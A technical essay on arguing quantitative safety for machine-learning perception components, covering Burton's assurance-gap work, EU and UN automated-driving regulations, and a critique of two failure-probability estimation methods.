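| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation from an incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
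| False detection | Accidental correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set | Checks on the output |
| False detection | A shift between training and operating conditions | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The table helps find gaps. For instance, nothing catches a misclassification during operation, so the design itself has to keep that error rare enough. Burton notes that false detections are often easier to handle with a filter than missed pedestrians. A team can therefore train the model to miss fewer people, even if it produces more false detections, and use a filter to remove them. The filter needs testing for both kinds of error, as SMIRK's safeguard showed.

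Burton also gives a metric for each measure, but most of the metrics are only indirectly related to a failure rate. The metric for a balanced training set is the data's coverage of a model of the ODD. A team could achieve full coverage and still not know how many pedestrians the detector misses. The metric for a robustness certificate is the strength of disturbance it covers, which doesn't measure how often stronger disturbances occur.

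The metrics for the confidence values are the remaining accuracy rate, which is the share of all inputs on which the model is confident and right, and the remaining error rate, which is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A team might require a remaining accuracy rate of 95%, with errors spread equally over all scenarios. Whether 95% is enough depends on what the sensor fusion does with the other 5%, so the team can't set the figure by looking at the model alone.

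Diagnostic coverage, which appears in three of the table's six rows, is the metric that can be used most directly in calculating the failure rate. The table contains no target or measured value for any metric.

### The inductive step

Burton combines the evidence in a formula. For each property *k*, the team selects test samples that meet the contract's assumptions and checks two conditions:

- The result for the property reaches its validation target, VTₖ.
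- The operation-time measures catch at least the required share of the related errors, DCₖ.

If both conditions hold for every property, the team infers that 1 − λ ≥ AC. Burton marks this last step as inductive and calls it a "leap of faith", which well-chosen evidence should make as small as possible.

The formula does not specify how to calculate AC from the targets. A detector might find 99% of pedestrians in fog, keep 98% of its detections when engineers add sensor noise, and have training data that cover 95% of the ODD model. These numbers have different units and describe overlapping problems, so they cannot be multiplied or averaged into a probability. They also do not measure how the detector performs when fog and sensor noise occur together.

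The formula also leaves out a second step. Its conclusion concerns λ, the measured failure rate, while the original acceptance condition concerns the inputs the car will meet on the road. A team that establishes the conclusion about λ still has to argue that its sample represents those inputs.

The notation is also flawed if read literally, because it states each validation target as "if all samples meet the assumptions, then the result reaches the target". Such a statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a single image from outside the assumptions would make the target count as met. Burton clearly means that the samples must meet the assumptions and the result must reach the target.

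Burton wants researchers to show that their methods reduce safety-related failures as well as improving a score. One way to test this would be to train 20 versions of a detector, score each for robustness, and count how often each one misses a pedestrian for long enough to cause a collision. If the more robust versions fail less often, robustness should count as some evidence in the safety case. This test would work for detectors that fail once in 1,000 encounters, but if they fail once in 100 million, there would be too few failures to compare, and somebody would have to assume that more robust detectors still fail less often.

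### Doubts without numbers

A year later, Burton and Herd called the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap". In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, they sort the doubts behind it using a four-level hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to 3,000 encounters without a failure, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Kind of doubt | Example |
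|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether the next pedestrian steps out from behind a van |
| 2 | Statistical confidence | 3,000 passes could still be luck |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | All the encounters took place in summer |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what is relevant | A kind of pedestrian that nobody has considered |

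The 95% in the earlier calculation covers only level 2. Burton and Herd think that reliable numbers are no longer possible at level 4 and that engineers there have to rely mostly on qualitative judgement. They also grade the severity of each doubt, from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. For an argument to deserve high confidence, all its claims should have only mild uncertainty at every level.

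Pedestrian recognition does not meet this standard. Burton and Herd judge that its input space can be defined only qualitatively, which leaves room for severe uncertainty or ignorance about what pedestrians look like. They suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, as Salay and Czarnecki did in 2018. They also suggest restricting the environment and continuing to collect observations after release.

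Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have similar problems. To evaluate one, engineers must define "unfamiliar", which requires a good definition of the familiar inputs. They also need examples of unfamiliar inputs, which are rare by nature. Even a detector that works well may not lower the failure rate much, because the model may fail mainly on inputs that look ordinary. Burton and Herd recommend targeted experiments to measure how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how many errors they cause.

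A small doubt about the safety argument can matter more than the test results. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a system has the target failure probability of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their test data were unrepresentative and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Averaged over both possibilities, the failure probability is about 1 in 91,000, or 11 times the target. Another million tests with the same kind of data would barely change this average, but a week of filming in a different city might change it more.

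Burton and Herd propose two loops for reducing the doubts. In the inner loop, the team collects data, trains, evaluates and analyses the causes of errors until the argument is convincing or the team has to renegotiate the requirements. The outer loop starts once the system is in use. New observations can justify looser restrictions, or they can contradict an assumption and force the team to restrict the system or withdraw it.

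This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, but it conflicts with the arithmetic because each retraining produces a new detector, and the old one's failure-free encounters no longer count in full. Burton and Herd require evidence that an update does not make other properties unacceptably worse. A regression test can provide some of this, but at a target of 1 in a million it would have to be very large to detect a small deterioration.

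In the 2023 seminar, Burton answered yes to the question of whether machine learning will ever be safe enough, but the next questions on the slides are for which levels of complexity and under which definition of "safe enough". The slides contrast neural networks for detecting pedestrians with simple regression models that estimate a sensor value. The tyre-noise component belongs near the simple end of this range.

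### The figure in European law

Regulators could define "safe enough" for cars, and the European Union has come closest to doing so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers must define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

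A footnote gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, which manufacturers could consider. It is based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

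The figure is therefore a suggestion for the whole vehicle, not a limit for a detector. To show with 95% confidence, from driving alone, that its vehicles meet the figure, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register up to 1,500 automated vehicles of one type a year. If all 1,500 drove 12 hours a day, they would take more than four and a half years to reach that total, and the software would have to stay essentially the same throughout.

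A developer can work down from the figure to a detector, although several of the steps need data that may not exist. With invented values, the calculation might be:

1. The vehicle may cause 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour, and the developer allots a tenth of these, 10⁻⁸, to missed pedestrians.
2. The car meets ten pedestrians an hour for whom it has to brake.
3. One in ten of the pedestrians it fails to detect in time dies.
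4. The system may then miss 10⁻⁸ / (10 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁸ of these pedestrians, or one in 100 million.

This is the limit in the radar example above. If the car meets 100 such pedestrians an hour instead of ten, the limit becomes ten times stricter. The share allotted to missed pedestrians is a choice, and the other two values depend on the route, the speed and how people behave around the car. The regulation leaves all three values to the manufacturer.

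It also requires the manufacturer to have an overall validation target and to show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the risk is no higher than with manual driving. Checking each scenario would prevent good results on empty roads from hiding bad results near roadworks, where SMIRK's problem with construction workers would matter. But if a scenario accounts for 1% of the permitted deaths, its limit is 10⁻⁹ an hour, and showing that by driving alone would take 3 billion hours. Manufacturers will have to rely on simulation and tests of selected situations, and then argue that the results apply to real driving.

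The approval authority makes spot checks to see whether the argument is understandable and logical, and whether the validation plans are strong enough. Manufacturers must also report the uncertainty of their results. An authority could use this requirement to ask for confidence intervals, although the regulation sets no limit on acceptable uncertainty.

Some numerical requirements specify what the vehicle must do in a given situation rather than how often it may fail. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. An authority can check such requirements on a test track.

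*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026, left the footnote unchanged. It adds rules for valet parking systems so that manufacturers can sell them in unlimited numbers. At speeds up to 30 km/h, the system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. In Burton's terms this is an AC of 1, which no finite number of tests can establish.

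The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the valet parking tests. One test uses the smallest object the system must detect, which testers place in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or on a ramp. If these were eight random encounters, passing all of them would rule out only failure probabilities above 31%, at 95% confidence. The test is more informative than that because testers choose difficult positions, but its value comes from engineering judgement rather than statistics.

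### The UN rules in late 2026

The United Nations has chosen to rely on the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel instruments, a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement and a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement. The UN's vehicle regulations forum adopted the new framework in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

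The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027.

The draft UN regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system be free from unreasonable safety risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the draft as using a safety case instead of a single bright-line performance metric. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, gave a similar explanation, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The representative said the rules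 rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

The technical regulation also requires validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China's representative said the country's national rules would build on the draft but add more detailed provisions. Guidance on what evidence to provide was still a draft in the spring, and a revised version was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

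A competent and careful driver is a sensible benchmark, but it is hard to turn into a number. Accident statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a manufacturer has to estimate how many of the deaths a careful driver would have avoided. This estimate could easily change the criterion by a factor of two, and two manufacturers could defend different values.

The emphasis on monitoring makes statistical sense because large fleets collect evidence quickly. If 100,000 vehicles each drive 12 hours a day, they cover 30 million hours in 25 days. But if their true risk were ten times the EU's indicative figure, about 30 people would die in that time. Monitoring can supply evidence that no manufacturer could collect before release, but collecting it exposes the public to a risk that nobody has yet measured.

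## Two methods for arguing to a failure probability

Manufacturers who want a failure rate for a learned component must work out the permitted rate themselves and then show that the component stays below it. Two research groups have set out calculations for this. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the possible inputs into small regions and add up the errors in each. Kläs and colleagues test the model on a random sample of inputs and then adjust the result for what happens in operation.

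### From a hazard to a permitted error rate

Dong and colleagues' main case study is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. It has to recognise each object, keep a safe distance from it and return to its docking cage. The analysis begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers apply guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" to the data flows between components. For example, if the object detector passes a wrong value to the path planner, the robot may hit the pipeline.

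The engineers write out the chain of events from the wrong value to the collision. They then combine such chains into a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can make the system fail. With probabilities in the tree, they can work backwards from a limit for the system to a limit for each component. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot is allowed to come too close to a pipeline on at most one approach in 100,000. It does so only if the detector misclassifies the pipeline and the acoustic guidance also fails. If the guidance fails on one approach in 100 and the two failures are independent, the detector may misclassify the pipeline on at most one approach in 1,000.

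Dong and colleagues do not put numbers in their own tree, so their case study does not give an error rate that the detector has to meet. They recommend basing the system limit on the performance of human divers and operators of remote-controlled robots, but they expect a lack of data on both and urge the industry to collect it.

### Weighting errors by use

The quantity they estimate is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input, λ. It depends on the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in use:

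λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in region *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that region. Suppose 90% of inputs come from clear water, where the detector misclassifies 1 in 10,000, and 10% come from murky water, where it misclassifies 1 in 100. Then λ = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1.1 in 1,000, which is just over the limit from the fault tree. Halving the error rate in clear water would barely change the total, but halving it in murky water would bring the total down to about 0.6 in 1,000.

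The estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. The team finds this size from the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. Draw random points from each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
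4. Add up the weighted results and combine their uncertainties into an upper bound.

Dong and colleagues first try this on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a square. They divide the square into 62,500 cells and estimate an error probability of 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. (The published variance fits this bound only if it is really a standard deviation, which is probably a labelling slip.)

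But the model's error on ordinary test points was 1.8%, almost four times the upper bound. On another artificial data set, the test error was 8.0% and the estimate was 0.83%. If the test points are a random sample of the inputs met in use, the test error and the estimate should both approximate the same probability. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' robustness, but a robust model can still be consistently wrong.

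A likely cause is the treatment of cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the correct label there, so the method takes a vote among the model's answers. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote picks the wrong answer as the correct label, and the method counts the cell as free of errors. Dong and colleagues admit that the assumption behind the vote is strong if the model performs very badly in some regions, which are the most important regions to find when making a safety case.

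### Results on images and robots

Images have too many pixels for a grid of cells, so the team trains a second network to compress each image to a few numbers (8 for the robot's camera images) and estimates the operational profile from those. The team then selects images at random, adds noise to each, counts the errors and takes a weighted average.

Results were very different on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, the standard collection of small photographs mentioned earlier. Adversarial training means training a model on images that an attack has altered to mislead it.

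| Data and training | Error on test images | Estimated error probability in use |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the choice between the two models depends on whether noise like this occurs in use. Adversarial training nearly doubles the error on clean images but reduces the estimated error with noise by more than two thirds.

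The estimates for the digits are harder to believe. The ordinary model's estimate is a fiftieth of its test error, even though the method adds noise to the images. The estimate uses 70,000 samples, the same as the number of images in the whole collection. Since 60,000 of those images are training data, the estimate probably includes images the model was trained on.

The formula for images also seems to account twice for how often each region occurs in use. In the underwater example, a random sample of 1,000 images from use contains 900 from clear water and 100 from murky water, so an unweighted average already gives the true value of 1.1 in 1,000. If the two regions are equally large, the published formula would weight each clear image by a further 0.9 and each murky one by a further 0.1, giving 2.2 in 10,000, about a fifth of the true value. For data that represent real use, the unweighted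 average that Dong and colleagues report for comparison would be the better estimate. For the ordinary MNIST model, that average was higher than the test error.

In the underwater study, which ran in a simulator, adversarial training lowered the estimated error probability. It may have made the detector less accurate on a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, where mean average precision on test images fell from 0.99 to 0.80 and the score for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

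The most convincing check is on CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Its model is a decision tree with 11 inputs. The method's estimate agreed with a direct calculation from 100,000 random samples, and the method found rare errors more easily when the disturbances were very small. This supports the method for models with few inputs, but the problems with images remain.

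### Two claims about a factory vehicle

Kläs and colleagues build on the same two claims that Adler and Klaes made in the ExamAI project: the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the probability of a dangerous failure is below a target. They worked out the structure in 2021 for an automated guided vehicle that carries materials around a factory.

A forklift driver watches where people are walking, looks for eye contact and understands a wave that gives the forklift right of way. A driverless vehicle can be as flexible only if a model recognises such signals. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave, because the vehicle may then drive towards a person who expects it to stop. The target is to make this error in no more than one of N cases, with N left open.

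N could come from a comparison with human drivers, or from the principle that a new machine must not noticeably raise anybody's risk of death. The comparison with drivers can lead to a less demanding target. Either way, somebody has to convert accidents per year into errors per gesture, a step the example leaves out.

The claim about practicability has no fixed threshold. The team therefore records how much each safety measure improves the model and keeps making improvements as long as the gain justifies the cost. It stops searching for better training settings when further searching brings no reasonable improvement.

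This makes the claim depend on the business case, so a maker of cheap vehicles could justify stopping early. The target limits this reasoning. It rules out, even if no better one exists, a sign recogniser that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong.

As in the ExamAI proposal, building and analysing the model count only towards practicability. This rule is useful because it stops a developer from presenting a long list of good practices as evidence of a low failure rate.

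### Adjusting a test result for operation

In 2022 Kläs and colleagues turned the target claim into a calculation. Their example is a stop-sign recogniser for German roads, which may miss a sign without warning the rest of the car in at most 2 of 1,000 images. The developers want 99.99% confidence in their statistics. If they test the recogniser on 100,000 images with stop signs and nothing else can go wrong, it must miss fewer than 149 of them.

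The car may also leave the conditions that the test covers. It might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, the calculation treats every such image as a failure. Safeguards in operation can offset some of the total:

failure probability ≤ T × (1 − S − D) + S × (1 − E)

T is the upper limit on the miss rate from testing, and S is the probability that an image is outside the scope. D is the share of misses that a monitor catches, and E is the share of out-of-scope images that the car detects.

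| What the calculation includes | Permitted T, perfect labels | Permitted T, one label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 2.0 in 1,000 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 0.05% of images outside the scope | 1.5 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 |
| A monitor that catches at least 30% of misses | 2.1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| A GPS check for leaving Germany | 2.5 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |

The 30% comes from a monitor that catches 85 of about 200 misses. The observed share is 43%, but so few misses support only a claim of about 30% at this confidence level, so using the lower figure is sensible.

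The recogniser in the example would still fail. With 200 misses in 100,000 images, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 2.6 in 1,000, which is above the calculated maximum even with every safeguard and perfect labels. To pass, it could miss no more than about 190 of them.

One possible monitor is an uncertainty wrapper, which is software around the model that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022), the wrapper considers how well the model fits its task, the quality of the input and whether the input is in scope. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by quality, and each group has its own estimate. A slight change in one feature can therefore move an input to a group with a very different estimate. The study tested five ways to smooth these jumps,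 using simulated pedestrians. All five worked but were harder to interpret and needed more computation.

For a safety case, the estimate must also address the specific failure that is dangerous. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) links the estimate to such a failure, for example an output that is too high, and to a required confidence level.

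General detectors of unfamiliar inputs get no credit in the calculation because they are hard to evaluate, as Burton and Herd described. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using them. The GPS check gets credit because its task is well defined. The example assumes that the check detects 99% of images from abroad and that these make up half of all out-of-scope images, so E is 0.495.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) illustrates why this caution is reasonable. It applies SafeML, one such detector, to images that a classifier got wrong, and SafeML flags them as unfamiliar. But the test compares the colours of a single image with those of a whole class of training images, and many correctly classified images would probably differ from their class too. An engineer can't judge the detector without knowing how often it flags correctly classified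 images.

### When use is unknown or changes

Both calculations need data that represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class instead. They suggest reweighting the data using expert judgment and records from similar products, and updating the operational profile while the system runs. Kläs and colleagues let the probability of leaving the scope grow over time, for example as towns introduce new kinds of vehicle. Their calculation does not cover changes within the scope, such as a wetter winter, unless the developers repeat the test with new data.

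A cautious developer can use a range for each region's share of use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for teams of language-model agents, with a range that narrows as usage records accumulate. If the records show only that murky water makes up between 5% and 20% of the underwater robot's use, the robot's error probability is between 0.6 and 2.1 in 1,000. A safety case would have to use the higher figure.

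The assumed mix of tasks can affect estimated reliability more than the choice of model does. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Its average score is 73% if the two tests are weighted equally and 87% if the easier test is weighted nine to one.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weight each estimate by how often the situation occurs. They tested a YOLOv12 detector on dashcam images containing 24,650 labelled people. It found 65% of them both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Weighting the situations gave the same average as pooling all the results, but with 21 times as much uncertainty because some situations had so little data.

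Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn as a situation that mainly needs more data before anyone can judge it. That seems too lenient. The system found only 5 of 22 people, so the true detection rate is very probably below one half, which is reason enough to keep the car from driving itself in such fog. They also show that the estimates depend on recognising the situation correctly. When they moved results from clear days into the fog group, the fog estimate rose noticeably because the group had so few real fog observations.

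### Wrong labels and dependent errors

In the stop-sign calculation, Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the developers must find fewer than 64 misses in their 100,000 images to meet their target, instead of fewer than 149. If the target were stricter than 1 in 1,000, no test result could meet it until they improved the labels. Relabelling the test images may therefore be a cheaper way to meet a target than improving the model.

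Labels are harder to obtain once a car is on the road. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a car's planned action. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, nobody can observe whether braking was necessary, and the label depends on reconstructing what the car would otherwise have done. Their method treats these labels as correct. They also found that failure records that do not distinguish misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

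The most serious problem with the stop-sign calculation is that it treats all 100,000 images as independent. If the images come from video with 50 frames of each sign, and the recogniser tends to miss a sign in all its frames or in none, the developers have only about 2,000 independent tests. Even with no misses, these would support the target with only 98% confidence, not 99.99%.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) combine successive answers from a traffic-sign recogniser and base the uncertainty estimate on the whole sequence, which improved both the answers and the estimates. This helps the car while it is driving, but the developers still need to test on enough different signs.

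Dong and colleagues avoid repeated frames by counting only the first image in which each object appears. The safety case then needs separate arguments that the detector places the object correctly, reports it in time and tracks it, all of which they leave for future work. They also assume that the estimates for different regions are independent, but concede that this is hard to justify. If one cell is mislabelled, its neighbours probably are too, so the very narrow bound in the Siemens example is too optimistic.

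### Images and very small targets

The two methods handle high-dimensional images differently. Random testing doesn't require a map of the input space, so the stop-sign calculation is the same for small and large images. Dong and colleagues have to compress the image first, and their compression network blurs the background. That may be harmless for a gas tank in a pool, but for a car, the blurred part could contain a distant pedestrian.

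Their method seems better suited to very small probabilities, because it can estimate rare errors around a single image. For one handwritten digit, it estimated that random noise would cause an error with a probability of about 6 in 10 billion billion. This estimate assumes a particular kind of noise, and no engineer could confirm that a real camera's noise matches that assumption closely enough to support such a small probability. The same model's estimated error probability over all images was about 5 in 10,000, so the total depends on other, more difficult images.

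If the detector fails once in 100 times with people in unusual clothing, the developers must show that such people make up no more than one encounter in a million to meet the earlier limit of one missed pedestrian in 100 million. The calculation by Kläs and colleagues allows the car to be outside its scope in at most one encounter in 100 million, unless it reliably detects when this happens. The stop-sign example assumes one image in 2,000. Neither figure can come from expert judgement alone, and the final test would still need the enormous samples described in the previous section.

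Both methods are therefore more realistic for components with modest targets and an independent safeguard. Kläs and colleagues' calculation is probably the better starting point for images, because it has fewer hidden assumptions and an assessor can check each number separately. Grouping the results by situation, as Herd and colleagues do, would show where the errors are.

### Follow-up work and use in practice

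*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reviews later ways to estimate how often random noise causes an error. Zhao, who also worked on the underwater study, still considers it an open problem to connect such estimates rigorously to the safety of a whole system. Engineers have to model each system separately, and complete case studies are missing. Zhao also noted that there was no standard benchmark, but *PRBench* (2025) has since provided one.

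*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for building assurance cases in Python notebooks, which data scientists already use. This is a practical improvement because the people who know whether a test set is representative can record the evidence themselves. The paper's example covers only the part of the argument about test data quality.

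Kläs and colleagues planned to try the full structure on several real applications. CORONET is the closest either method has come to a product in use, but the researchers there assessed an existing model without making a safety case for it. No published industrial safety case appears to rely on either calculation.
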